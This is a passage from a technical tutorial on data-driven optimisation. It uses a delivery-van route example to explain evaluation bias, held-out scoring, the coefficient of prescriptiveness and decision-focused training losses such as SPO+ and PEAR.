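| 4 | 12.0 | 25.3 |
| 9 | 16.0 | 19.6 |
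| 19 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
| Unlimited | 18.0 | 18.0 |

With nine days of data and no covariates, SAA already has a lower cost on new days than the pipeline with exact conditional means, whose cost is 25.

Mak and colleagues use the bias to check how good a proposed single decision is. On a fresh sample, they calculate its average cost and subtract the lowest average cost that any single decision achieves on that sample. The result is never negative, and on average it overstates the gap in expected cost between the proposed decision and the best one. They average the result over several samples and allow for sampling error to get a cautious upper limit on that gap. They tested the method on four planning problems, including a telecommunications network with about $10^{70}$ possible scenarios.

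A pipeline's predicted cost has a similar bias. With ten wet mornings in the log, the solver compares the bridge's recorded average with 30 minutes and picks the smaller. The journey time it reports averages 28.5 minutes over possible logs, but the van's actual average is 30.8. The reported time is too low on average because the solver is most likely to choose the bridge when the log understates the bridge's travel time.

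*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the bias can persist even when one model chooses the decisions and another, fitted to separate data, evaluates them. Both models can share systematic errors, for example because they are misspecified. The paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities was designed so that no assignment could raise employment above the level under random assignment. Model-based evaluation still produced an estimated gain of about 60 per cent, within the range of 22 to 75 per cent that earlier research had reported for real programmes. One of the teams behind that research has since produced estimates that do not rely on such a model.

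Evaluation is hard in that setting because nobody observes how a refugee would have fared in another city. It is easier for the dispatcher because her log records the bridge time whichever road the van took, and the motorway always takes 30 minutes. She can therefore calculate the actual cost of either route on mornings left out of the training data.

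## Scoring a pipeline on held-out data

The dispatcher sets aside part of the log before training so that she can estimate what her pipeline's decisions would cost on new mornings. She then goes through five steps.

1. She fits the prediction model to the training mornings only. From the same mornings she finds the SAA decision, the single road with the lowest average time.
2. For each held-out morning, she gives the model the weather and nothing else, passes the prediction to the solver and notes which road it picks.
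3. She looks up how long that road took. The average over all held-out mornings is the pipeline's cost.
4. She works out the average time of the SAA road on the same mornings.
5. She runs the solver on the times recorded each morning to find the fastest road in hindsight. The average of these times is the perfect-foresight cost.

Suppose the training log is long, so the model predicts 24 minutes for the bridge on dry mornings and 32 on wet ones, and the SAA road is the bridge. The held-out data has 50 dry mornings, 5 of them with jams, and 50 wet mornings, 15 of them with jams. On this data, the pipeline averages 27 minutes, always taking the bridge averages 28, and perfect foresight averages 22.

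As Bertsimas and Kallus point out, the held-out average is an unbiased estimate of the rule's expected cost if the held-out data is independent of the training data. The dispatcher loses that independence if she tries twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest held-out cost. That cost is probably too low, because some models will have done well by luck. She needs a third set of mornings, a validation set, for choosing between models. If traffic changes over the years, she should also split the log by date, so that every training morning comes before the test mornings.

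### Why the solver's own estimate is too low

The solver returns a predicted cost with every decision, but these costs are too low on average, as in the earlier example with ten wet mornings, even if the prediction for each road is unbiased. Averaging them is therefore not a reliable test of the pipeline.

Take two routes that both truly cost 10. Each prediction is off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the other. The solver picks the lower prediction, which is 11 only if both errors are $+1$. This happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower prediction is 9. The predicted cost of the chosen route therefore averages

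$$\tfrac34\times 9+\tfrac14\times 11=9.5,$$

although the van always takes 10. The decision is as good as it can be, since the routes are equally fast, but the reported cost is half a minute too low.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option chosen for having it falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall would be about 2.

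The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as the original article reported. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07.

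The same thing happens in any linear problem. Let $\hat y$ be a prediction whose average over possible training logs is the true mean $\mu$. Then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\hat y^\top z\Big]\ \le\ \min_{z\in\mathcal Z}\mu^\top z\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[\mu^\top z(\hat y)\big].$$

The average cost that the solver reports is a lower bound on the lowest achievable expected cost, and the average cost that the van incurs is an upper bound. When the cost is not linear, the gap between the two averages can be large even without estimation error. For example, a newsvendor who orders the predicted demand of 10 has a predicted cost of zero but an actual average cost of 25.

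Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. Suppose that the true costs of routes vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, that prediction errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and that both are normal. Among routes with a prediction of 9, the true cost averages 9.5, halfway between the prediction and the overall mean. If the dispatcher replaces each prediction with the average true cost of routes that have that prediction, the cost she expects for the chosen route is right on average. The adjustment doesn't change which route looks cheapest when all the predictions are equally reliable, as here, but it can when some are noisier than others, because the noisier ones move further towards the mean.

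The adjustment depends on knowing how the true costs vary. A held-out test doesn't need that knowledge, because the held-out outcomes had no influence on the choice. It does need a record of what each decision would have cost, which many businesses lack. A shop that charges one price a day never learns what it would have sold at another. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two had filled in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. Misspecification can let the bias survive separate evaluation data. So can modern methods that deliberately pull uncertain estimates towards zero, because they can make the model that chooses the decision and the model that evaluates it wrong in the same direction.

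If past decisions were random with known probabilities, inverse probability weighting works without a model. Say the shop used to pick one of two prices each day by tossing a coin. To score a new pricing rule, it keeps the days on which the coin gave the price the rule would have chosen, and counts each of them twice. The estimate is unbiased if the rule comes from other data. With fifty possible prices, however, only about one day in fifty would match, and the estimate would be very noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) accounts for this noise by choosing a rule that trades off the expected gain against how clearly such a test could detect that gain.

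### The coefficient of prescriptiveness

A cost of 27 minutes means little by itself. Bertsimas and Kallus place it on a scale that runs from SAA to perfect foresight:

$$P=1-\frac{\hat C_{\text{rule}}-\hat C_{\text{PF}}}{\hat C_{\text{SAA}}-\hat C_{\text{PF}}},$$

where the three costs are the averages from the held-out test. They call $P$ the coefficient of prescriptiveness. It is 0 for a rule that costs as much as SAA and 1 for a rule that matches perfect foresight. The dispatcher's pipeline scores $1-(27-22)/(28-22)\approx0.17$, because it saves 1 of the 6 minutes between the two benchmarks.

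The model for this measure was $R^2$, the share of the variance in the outcome that a prediction explains. On held-out data,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(\tilde y_i-\hat f(\tilde x_i))^2}{\sum_i(\tilde y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average outcome in the training data and the tildes mark held-out cases. A prediction that always equals $\bar y$ scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Poursoltani, Delage and Georghiou (2023), in *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization*, show that the two measures coincide when the decision is a single number $z$ and the cost is $(z-Y)^2$. Perfect foresight then costs nothing and the SAA decision is $\bar y$, so the formula for $P$ turns into the one for $R^2$. The factory manager with a squared penalty for missing demand could use either.

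With other costs the two can differ widely. The newsvendor who knows whether a day is quiet or busy had a predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.75. If she has a long log, the costs we worked out earlier give these scores.

| | Shortage costs 9, surplus costs 1 | Both cost 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the exact conditional mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $P$ of ordering the conditional mean | −0.39 | 0.50 |
| $P$ of the full-information rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |

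A negative $P$ means the rule costs more than ignoring the covariates. In the first column, this happens because the mean is the wrong summary of demand. It can also happen with linear costs, when a short log gives poor predictions. $P$ has no lower limit, since a rule can be arbitrarily worse than SAA.

Even the best possible rule scores only 0.50 in the table. As the data grows, the highest score that any rule can expect approaches

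$$P^{\max}=\frac{V_{\mathrm{SD}}-V_{\mathrm{FI}}}{V_{\mathrm{SD}}-V_{\mathrm{PF}}},$$

which is the value of the covariates divided by the expected value of perfect information. It equals 1 only if the covariates reveal everything that matters for the decision. In the van example it is $1/6$, so the dispatcher's score of 0.17 is already the maximum. A low $P$ can therefore mean that the covariates are weak or that the rule makes poor use of them. She can't tell which from one score, but if another rule scores higher on the same mornings, there was more to gain from the weather data.

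The score also depends on how good the SAA decision is. When a shortage costs 9 and the log has only four days, the newsvendor's SAA order costs an average of 25.3 on new days. Ordering the exact conditional mean costs an average of 25, so its score, calculated from these averages, is 0.01. Against SAA with unlimited data, the same rule scores −0.39.

$P$ is unreliable on small test sets because it is a ratio of differences. The dispatcher's pipeline beats the bridge only if more than a quarter of the held-out wet mornings have jams. With 50 wet mornings and a true jam rate of 30 per cent, the best weather-based rule gets a negative score about 22 per cent of the time. With 200 wet mornings, the figure falls to about 5 per cent.

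If SAA performs almost as well as perfect foresight, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is not very informative. Poursoltani and colleagues found this in a shortest-path data set from earlier research, where the best route chosen without covariates did nearly as well as the routes chosen with hindsight. They generated new correlations between covariates and travel times for their own tests.

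### Normalised regret

Machine learning papers often use another scale, which doesn't involve SAA. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, define normalised regret as

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell\big(\hat z(\tilde x_i);\tilde y_i\big)}{\sum_i\big|\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}c(z;\tilde y_i)\big|},$$

the total decision loss on the test set divided by the total size of the perfect-foresight costs. The absolute value keeps the denominator positive in problems such as filling a knapsack with valuable items, where the cost is minus the value. Wan and Liu use the measure for knapsack, shortest-path and portfolio problems. Lower is better, and the dispatcher's pipeline scores $5/22$, or 23 per cent. Despite the name, the best rule based on the covariates does not score zero, because the numerator is decision loss and so includes the part that no predictor can remove.

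On a given test set, normalised regret and $P$ always rank rules in the same order, since both depend on the rule only through its total cost. But adding a fixed cost to every journey changes normalised regret and leaves $P$ the same. Suppose every journey also includes 100 minutes on a country road that the van can't avoid. The pipeline now averages 127 minutes, SAA 128 and perfect foresight 122. $P$ is still 0.17, while normalised regret drops from 23 to 4 per cent, although the pipeline still averages 5 minutes more than perfect foresight.

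Normalised regret also depends on whether the objective is cost or profit. The newsvendor's perfect-foresight cost is zero, so her normalised regret is undefined when she counts costs. Suppose she counts profits instead, earning 9 on each paper sold and losing 1 on each left over. With perfect foresight she would earn an average of 180 a day, so ordering the conditional mean has a normalised regret of $25/180$, about 14 per cent. $P$ is −0.39 whether she counts costs or profits.

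The ranking can change when researchers average scores over several problems. Here are two models' average journey times in two cities.

| | Perfect foresight | SAA | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 20 | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Second city | 100 | 102 | 102 | 100.5 |

Model A has normalised regrets of 10 and 2 per cent, an average of 6, while model B has 25 and 0.5 per cent, an average of about 13, so A is better by this measure. But B is better by $P$, because its values are 0.5 and 0.75, an average of 0.63, while A's are 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.4. In the second city SAA is only 2 minutes slower than perfect foresight, so saving a minute and a half there raises $P$ from 0 to 0.75 but lowers normalised regret by only 1.5 percentage points. If the company makes the same number of trips in each city, model A saves more time in total.

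### Shipment planning

Bertsimas and Kallus applied their measure to the simulated shipment problem mentioned earlier. A company stocks five warehouses (the paper's supplement lists four) before it knows the demand at twelve locations. Each unit costs \$5 to produce in advance. Once demand is known, the company ships from the warehouses at \$10 per unit of distance and can produce more for \$100 a unit. Three covariates, which evolve over time as market conditions might, help predict demand.

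Running short costs far more than having stock left over. With a single warehouse and a single location, a missing unit would cost \$95 more than one produced in advance and a surplus unit would waste \$5, so the newsvendor formula would set the stock level at the 0.95 quantile of demand. Plugging in a random forest's point prediction means stocking roughly the mean, so more data did not bring the cost of that approach down to the full-information cost.

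SAA generally beat the other methods when there were fewer than about 64 observations, but weighting past outcomes with a random forest did no worse than SAA even then. When Bertsimas and Kallus added covariates that were pure noise, some of the weighted-outcome methods got worse, but those based on trees and random forests hardly changed.

On 200 held-out observations, the weighted-outcome methods that reached the full-information cost had a $P$ of about 0.46, the highest value possible for this problem with any amount of data. The best possible $R^2$ is much lower, because the covariates explain an average of only 16 per cent of the variance in demand across the twelve locations. The gap probably arises because the covariates in this simulation also affect how spread out demand is, which helps in choosing how much to stock but does not raise the best possible $R^2$.

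When Bertsimas and Kallus varied how informative the covariates were, the plug-in decision's $P$ ranged from very negative to nearly 1. Most other methods scored zero when the covariates were unrelated to demand.

In a variant of the problem, the company also sets the price, and demand falls as the price rises. SAA does not account for this effect, so it raises the price without limit, sells nothing and earns zero profit. Almost any sensible rule would get a positive $P$ against this baseline. When a decision influences the outcome, a planner therefore needs a different reference rule, such as keeping the current price.

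### The media distributor

The study's other test used real data from the distribution arm of an international media company. The company ships about a billion discs a year to some 50,000 shops and manages their stock itself. Discs cost little to make, so the main constraint is shelf space, and a disc that doesn't sell takes the place of one that might have. Each week the company decides how many copies of each title to put in each shop. Bertsimas and Kallus looked only at films and television series sold in Europe.

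They combined four years of sales records with public data, including film ratings from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, box-office takings and local Google searches for each title. First-week sales correlated more strongly with the number of people who had rated a film on IMDb (0.25) than with the rating itself (0.02). They built 91 features from these data and trained random forests of 500 trees. The forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.67 on held-out data for new releases, which are the hardest to predict.

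The test covered 150 weeks from December 2011 to November 2014. For each week, Bertsimas and Kallus trained the forests only on earlier data, chose the stock levels and then compared them with what customers bought. $P$ averaged 0.88 over almost 20,000 shops.

That score came from the weighted-outcome method, with weights taken from the forests, not from a plug-in of the predicted mean. Bertsimas and Kallus also scored a point-prediction rule based on the same kind of forest. At the four shops they show separately, it had a $P$ of 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 and 0.40, while the weighted method had 0.89, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.86. The point-prediction rule still beat the baseline by a wide margin, so the forecasts were useful even as point predictions. It did relatively worse on most major release dates, when demand was most uncertain.

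Part of the difference may come from how the point-prediction rule breaks ties. Suppose a shelf holds 10 discs and the forecasts are 12 copies of one title and 8 of another. Any full shelf with at most 8 copies of the second title is then predicted to sell out, so all these mixes are tied. Bertsimas and Kallus broke ties by dividing the space in proportion to the forecasts, and another method could have scored higher or lower.

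The 0.88 was harder to achieve because the baseline was stronger than ordinary SAA. It used a separate record of demand for each week since a title's release. The records show sales rather than demand, so when a title sold out, nobody knows how many more copies customers would have bought. Bertsimas and Kallus corrected for this in training. For scoring, they cut every shop's capacity to a quarter of its real size so that the simulated stock rarely exceeded what the records could confirm. The score therefore applies to a problem with tighter capacity limits than the company faces.

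If perfect foresight would have raised disc sales 5 per cent above the baseline, a $P$ of 0.88 would mean an increase of 4.4 per cent, not 88 per cent.

### When conditions change

Held-out mornings from the same log can't show how a pipeline would perform after a new stadium opens beside the bridge. Poursoltani and colleagues tested this kind of change on a simulated road network with 45 junctions, 97 road segments and 200 covariates. In each of 50 runs per setting, they trained on 400 observations and tested on 1,000 others, with each road's mean travel time raised by its own random percentage in the test data. Unequal increases can change which route is best for the average travel times, whereas raising every mean by the same percentage would not.

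Their ordinary rule uses a random forest to estimate the distribution of travel times and picks the route with the lowest expected time. Because the cost is linear, this is the same as using the forest's mean travel times. They compared it with three cautious rules that optimise for the worst case over a set of distributions. The first minimises the worst-case expected journey time, the second minimises the worst-case expected decision loss, and the third, their own proposal, maximises the worst-case $P$. The table shows the average $P$ on the test data.

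| Largest possible increase per road | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| Worst-case journey time | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Worst-case decision loss | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Worst-case $P$ | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

For each value of the covariates, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the forest's estimate of its probability, where the planner chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha=0$, the set contains only the forest's estimate, and maximising $P$ is the same as minimising expected cost because the two benchmarks are fixed.

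To find the rule with the best guarantee, Poursoltani and colleagues turn the ratio into an inequality. A rule $\hat z$ has a $P$ of at least $\gamma$ under a distribution $F$ if

$$\mathbb E_F\big[c(\hat z(X);Y)\big]\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_F\big[c(\hat z_{\mathrm{SAA}};Y)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_F\Big[\min_{z\in\mathcal Z}c(z;Y)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a target between the cost of SAA and that of perfect foresight. For a given $\gamma$, the algorithm checks whether some rule meets the target under every distribution in the set. If so, it tries a higher $\gamma$, and if not, a lower one, halving the range each time. Seven rounds find the best $\gamma$ to within 0.01. The best $\gamma$ is never below zero, because the planner can always use the SAA decision.

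In the van example, $\alpha=0.5$ lets any probability double, up to 1. The estimated chance of a clear bridge on a wet morning is 70 per cent, so the set includes distributions in which wet mornings have no jams. Taking the motorway would then be worse than SAA's choice of the bridge. The only rule guaranteed to do no worse than SAA is SAA itself, so the van takes the bridge every morning.

The same tendency towards SAA explains the results on the larger network. With no change, the rule based on worst-case $P$ scored almost as well as the ordinary rule. As the changes grew, it chose routes closer to the SAA route. At the largest changes its average score was barely above zero, so it avoided the ordinary rule's losses mainly by making less use of the covariates.

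The rule took roughly half an hour per run to train, compared with about three minutes for the other cautious rules. All the cautious rules also had some help in the test, because Poursoltani and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on validation data in which they had also raised every road's mean travel time, by percentages drawn separately but from the same range as in the test. A dispatcher preparing for a new stadium would have to guess how much traffic it will bring.

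## Training the predictor on decision cost

A held-out test compares finished models by the cost of their decisions. Decision-focused learning uses that cost earlier, to choose the predictor's parameters. For linear costs, squared-error training and decision-focused training solve these two problems:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert y_i-f(x_i)\rVert^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(z(f(x_i));y_i\big).$$

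As before, $z(\hat y)$ is the solver's decision for the prediction $\hat y$. The second problem includes the solver, so the costs and constraints of the decision affect which predictor training selects. After training, the model predicts and the solver optimises as usual.

The decision loss is $y_i^\top z(f(x_i))-v(y_i)$, where $v(y_i)$ is the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Since $v(y_i)$ doesn't depend on the model, minimising the average realised cost gives the same predictor. Training, like a held-out test, requires a log of how long both roads took each morning.

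### A loss without a slope

Suppose the model predicts a single travel time of $a$ minutes for the bridge on wet mornings, and the motorway is known to take 30 minutes. The average decision loss is 9 minutes for every $a$ below 30 and 7 minutes for every $a$ above 30.

Gradient-based training, the standard method for neural networks, repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With squared error, training moves a prediction of 29 towards 32. The decision loss has no slope at 29, so the prediction stays there, although 31 would save 2 minutes on average.

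Using many different mornings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model predicts $a$ plus an amount that depends on rainfall. Raising $a$ slightly then moves the prediction past 30 on a few mornings, which changes the average loss. But the slope of the loss on each morning is still zero, so the average slope is zero too. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, point out that the gradient of the expected loss therefore differs from the expected gradient.

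Finding the exact minimum is also hard. Two-class classification is a special case of the problem, and Elmachtoub and Grigas note that minimising the number of misclassified examples can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Approximate methods usually have to run the solver during training. With 1,000 past occasions and 100 passes through the log, calling the solver once per occasion on each pass takes 100,000 calls.

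### SPO+, a convex upper bound

Elmachtoub and Grigas train on a larger loss that does have a slope. Any decision $z$ that is optimal for the prediction $\hat y$ has the predicted cost $v(\hat y)$, so adding $2(v(\hat y)-\hat y^\top z)$ to its true cost changes nothing. They then make two changes that can only raise the result. They take the maximum over all feasible decisions instead of only the optimal ones, and they replace $v(\hat y)$ with $\hat y^\top z(y)$, the predicted cost of the decision that is truly best. This gives the SPO+ loss:

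$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat y;y)=\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\,(y-2\hat y)^\top z+2\hat y^\top z(y)-v(y).$$

The surrogate loss is an upper bound on the decision loss by construction. It is convex in the prediction because its first term is a maximum of linear functions and the rest is linear or constant. With a linear predictor, every local minimum of the training loss is therefore a global minimum.

Elmachtoub and Grigas treat the factor 2 as a choice of scale for the predictions, since doubling every prediction doesn't change the decision. They show that after the first change alone, a large enough factor would give the exact decision loss for a linear programme.

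To train with SPO+, the planner first computes the best decision $z(y_i)$ for every past outcome. Each update then needs one solver call per occasion, for the subgradient (the equivalent of a gradient where a function has kinks):

$$2\big(z(y)-z(2\hat y-y)\big).$$

The solver receives $2\hat y-y$, which is the true cost vector plus twice the prediction error. If the solver still finds the best route, the prediction stays the same. If not, the update lowers the predicted cost of segments that only the best route uses and raises it for segments that only the wrong route uses. On a clear morning, when the bridge takes 20 minutes, a prediction of 26 already leads to the right road, but doubling the error gives 32, so training keeps lowering the prediction until it reaches 25. SPO+ thus trains the predictor to leave a safety margin. In the two-class special case, it equals the hinge loss, which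 support vector machines use for the same purpose.

When the predictor is linear and the decision problem is a linear programme, duality turns training into one large linear programme. Adding a common penalty on large coefficients makes it a quadratic programme. Both versions need an explicit list of constraints and extra variables for each logged occasion, so gradient updates suit long logs better.

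Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising SPO+ recovers the conditional mean under four conditions. The costs must have a positive density everywhere and be symmetrically distributed about their mean. Exactly one decision must be optimal at the mean cost, and the feasible set must contain more than one decision. Normally distributed errors satisfy the first two conditions. Their counterexamples show that neither of these two is enough without the other.

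The bridge times are far from symmetric. On wet mornings the expected SPO+ loss is

$$0.7\max(0,\,2a-50)+0.3\max(0,\,90-2a),$$

which is 17.6 at the conditional mean of 32 and reaches its minimum of 12 at $a=25$. However long the log, SPO+ sends the van over the bridge on wet mornings, at a regret of 2 minutes. Squared error would have found the right road.

### Differentiating through a smooth problem

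When a small change in the prediction moves the decision a little, the loss has an ordinary gradient. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, train on it directly. Their model, with parameters $\theta$, predicts a distribution of the outcome, and the solver minimises the expected cost under that distribution. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\, c(\hat z;y)=\Big(\frac{\partial\hat z}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\, c(\hat z;y).$$

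One factor is how the realised cost changes with the decision, and the other is how the decision changes with the model. To find the second, Donti and colleagues differentiate the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum. This gives a system of linear equations, which they solve after each solver call.

The newsvendor loses 9 for each paper short and 1 for each left over. Suppose her model predicts normal demand with mean $m$ and a fixed standard deviation $s$, so that she orders $m+1.28s$. Raising $m$ by one raises the order by one, so when the model is trained on decision cost, the gradient with respect to $m$ is $-9$ after a day with a shortage and $+1$ after a day with a surplus. The updates balance when surpluses are nine times as common as shortages, which puts the order at the 0.9 quantile of demand. This works even if demand isn't normal. For uniform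 demand between 0 and 20, the correct mean and standard deviation would lead to an order of 17.4, so training raises $m$ from 10 to 10.6 to reach the best order of 18.

Donti and colleagues used this kind of compensation deliberately when they scheduled electricity generation for the next 24 hours. They assumed that demand was normally distributed with constant variance, which they knew was false, because it made the expected cost easy to calculate. A shortage cost 100 times as much as an excess of the same size, apart from a small quadratic term, and output could change only so much from one hour to the next. They first trained a neural network on squared error and then continued training it on the scheduling cost. On later data, its scheduling cost was 38.6 per cent lower than that of the network trained on squared error alone.

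The method needs curvature, which a linear programme doesn't have, so the usual remedy is to add a small quadratic penalty to the cost during training. A very small penalty leaves the loss almost flat, while a large one trains the model for a noticeably different problem. Lee and colleagues add that some software for this kind of training must solve badly conditioned equations, which can amplify small rounding errors.

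### Perturbing the predicted costs

Gupta and Huang get their slope from the optimal value $v$, which changes continuously even where the decision jumps. If we add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the true costs to the prediction, $v(\hat y+\lambda y)$ grows at the rate $y^\top z(\hat y)$. This rate is the realised cost of the plug-in decision. Their backward loss approximates it with a small step $h$:

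$$\hat\ell_h(\hat y;y)=\frac{v(\hat y)-v(\hat y-hy)}{h},\qquad \nabla_{\hat y}\,\hat\ell_h=\frac{z(\hat y)-z(\hat y-hy)}{h}.$$

Computing the gradient takes two solver calls and doesn't require knowing the best decision in hindsight. Because $v$ is concave, the backward step never understates the realised cost. An earlier method, black-box differentiation, effectively steps forward and so can understate it. A central version, which steps in both directions, did better than the backward one in Gupta and Huang's main simulation. Other researchers add random noise to the prediction and use the resulting changes in the decision to estimate a gradient.

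With $h=0.2$, the jump becomes a ramp between predictions of 28 and 30 on a clear morning, and between 30 and 36 on a morning with a jam. The table compares the losses for wet mornings, after subtracting the perfect-foresight cost of 23 minutes from the perturbation loss.

| Predicted bridge time | 20 | 25 | 29 | 32 | 36 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 480 | 385 | 345 | 336 | 352 | 505 |
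| Decision loss | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SPO+ | 15 | 12 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.8 | 28 |
| Perturbation loss, $h=0.2$ | 9 | 9 | 12.5 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

The SPO+ loss has a single minimum, but it is at a value where the van takes the wrong road. The perturbation loss is lowest from 36 upwards, where the van correctly takes the motorway, but a hump in the loss keeps training that starts too low from getting there. Training that starts at 25 doesn't move, and training that starts at 29 goes down to 28.

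Gupta and Huang prove that the predictor with the lowest average perturbation loss approaches the best one in its model class as the log grows, even if the model is misspecified. For linear programmes, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when $h$ does too. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a differentiable substitute loss. It assumes that predictions vary smoothly across occasions, which isn't true of a model whose only input is one of two kinds of weather. It also doesn't cover whether training will find the predictor with the lowest loss. In their experiments, they started from the SPO+ solution and chose $h$ on validation data. As they made the noise less symmetric, SPO+ got worse, while the perturbation losses did about as well as before.

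### Training on the projected error

For smooth problems, the projection theorem shows that the gradient of the decision loss is the prediction error with its harmless part removed. Lee and colleagues use this result in a training method called PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient), which follows these steps for each past occasion.

1. The solver finds the decision for the predicted costs, and its output shows which constraints are active.
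2. The algorithm computes the prediction error $e=\hat y-y$.
3. It solves $(JH^{-1}J^\top)u=JH^{-1}e$, which has one equation per active constraint, and uses $H^{-1}(e-J^\top u)$ as the gradient.

As before, $J$ contains the coefficients of the active constraints and $H$ is the curvature of the cost. The method needs one solver call per occasion and doesn't need the best decision in hindsight. It also avoids the larger system of equations that includes the inactive constraints.

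Linear programmes again need a small quadratic penalty. Even then, a decision at a corner may leave no feasible direction, which makes the gradient zero. Lee and colleagues therefore add back some of the error that the projection removed, scaled to a tenth of the length of the remaining gradient. This strengthens a weak gradient but doesn't help when the gradient is zero, because the added term is then zero too.

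The rivals compared with PEAR include LAVA, a method from *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) that needs no solver during training. For each past outcome, LAVA compares the predicted cost of the best corner with that of the neighbouring corners. This is enough because a corner is optimal exactly when none of its neighbours has a lower cost. Finding the neighbours can be difficult when many more constraints than necessary meet at a corner. Integer programmes have to be relaxed before LAVA can be applied.

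The tests used the five-by-five road grid and a knapsack problem with 100 items. A linear model predicted road costs or item values from five covariates, with 1,000 training cases and a limit of 600 seconds. The table gives normalised regret and training time for the most curved relation, a polynomial of degree 8.

| Method | Grid: regret | Grid: time | Knapsack: regret | Knapsack: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
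| SPO+ | 4.40% | 43 s | 0.76% | 600 s |
| Random perturbation | 5.24% | 49 s | 1.06% | 600 s |
| Black-box differentiation | 14.83% | 85 s | 1.08% | 600 s |
| LAVA | 6.19% | 45 s | 1.35% | 183 s |
| PEAR | 4.25% | 38 s | 0.44% | 272 s |

On the grid, PEAR and SPO+ differ by much less than the standard deviation across the five runs, which was more than a percentage point. PEAR has a clear lead on the knapsack problem. Squared-error training took six to nine seconds on the grid.

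In these tests the covariates determined the costs exactly. When Lee and colleagues multiplied each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, PEAR's lead over SPO+ on the grid nearly disappeared (10.4 against 10.5 per cent). It also narrowed on the knapsack problem, to 1.58 against 1.77 per cent.

They also tested PEAR on portfolios of large American shares, using data from 2010 to 2024. Its normalised regret was 85.4 per cent, against 87.4 and 87.9 for two standard packages that differentiate through the optimality conditions. The standard deviations were about 7 points over five runs, so these differences are too small to show which of the three is best. PEAR's speed advantage over the slower package is more convincing, as it trained in 122 seconds on average, against 322.

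### Training without optimal decisions

SPO+ and LAVA need the best decision for every past outcome before training starts, and in some problems these decisions take too long to compute. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) gives the example of dividing a city into delivery districts, where the exact solution for just 60 small areas and 10 districts can take about 400 days on a single processor core. Its method uses no derivatives and needs only the realised cost of decisions that the solver, or a faster approximate method, proposes during training.

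The algorithm tries small changes to the model's parameters, runs the solver for each and moves towards the changes that led to lower costs. If the wet-morning prediction is 29, it might try changes that move the prediction to 27 and 31, which give average journeys of 32 and 30 minutes. A change with average cost $C$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{-C/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours lower-cost changes. With $\tau=1$, the weights are 12 and 88 per cent, so the prediction moves up by 0.76 of the chosen step length. If the algorithm had tried 28.5 and 29.5 instead, the solver would have chosen the bridge both times and the prediction would not have moved.

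Training this way takes many solver calls. A linear model that predicts 40 road costs from five covariates and a constant has 240 coefficients, so trying each one in both directions means testing 480 models. Each test uses 32 past occasions, so one update takes 15,360 calls. Nguyen and colleagues can reduce the number of calls by searching in fewer directions.

On portfolio problems, their method had lower average regret than SPO+ and the other methods they compared. On knapsack and scheduling problems, it did about as well as the best of them. It was weaker on shortest paths, where nine of ten runs with the most curved relation reached the step limit before training converged.

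For the districting problem, Nguyen and colleagues compared the new method with DistrictNet, which learns from optimal divisions of small cities. The two methods' costs did not differ significantly over 35 test problems. On a much larger problem covering the Paris region, the best of the new method's ten runs had a cost about 2 per cent lower than DistrictNet's published result, though picking the best run favours the new method.

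Two other shortcuts replace the computationally demanding part of training with a learned approximation. Liu describes methods that fit a simple formula to sampled values of the decision loss and train the predictor on that formula, and others that train a neural network to imitate the solver. Errors in the network's imitation also affect the predictor.

### When the prediction stops being a forecast

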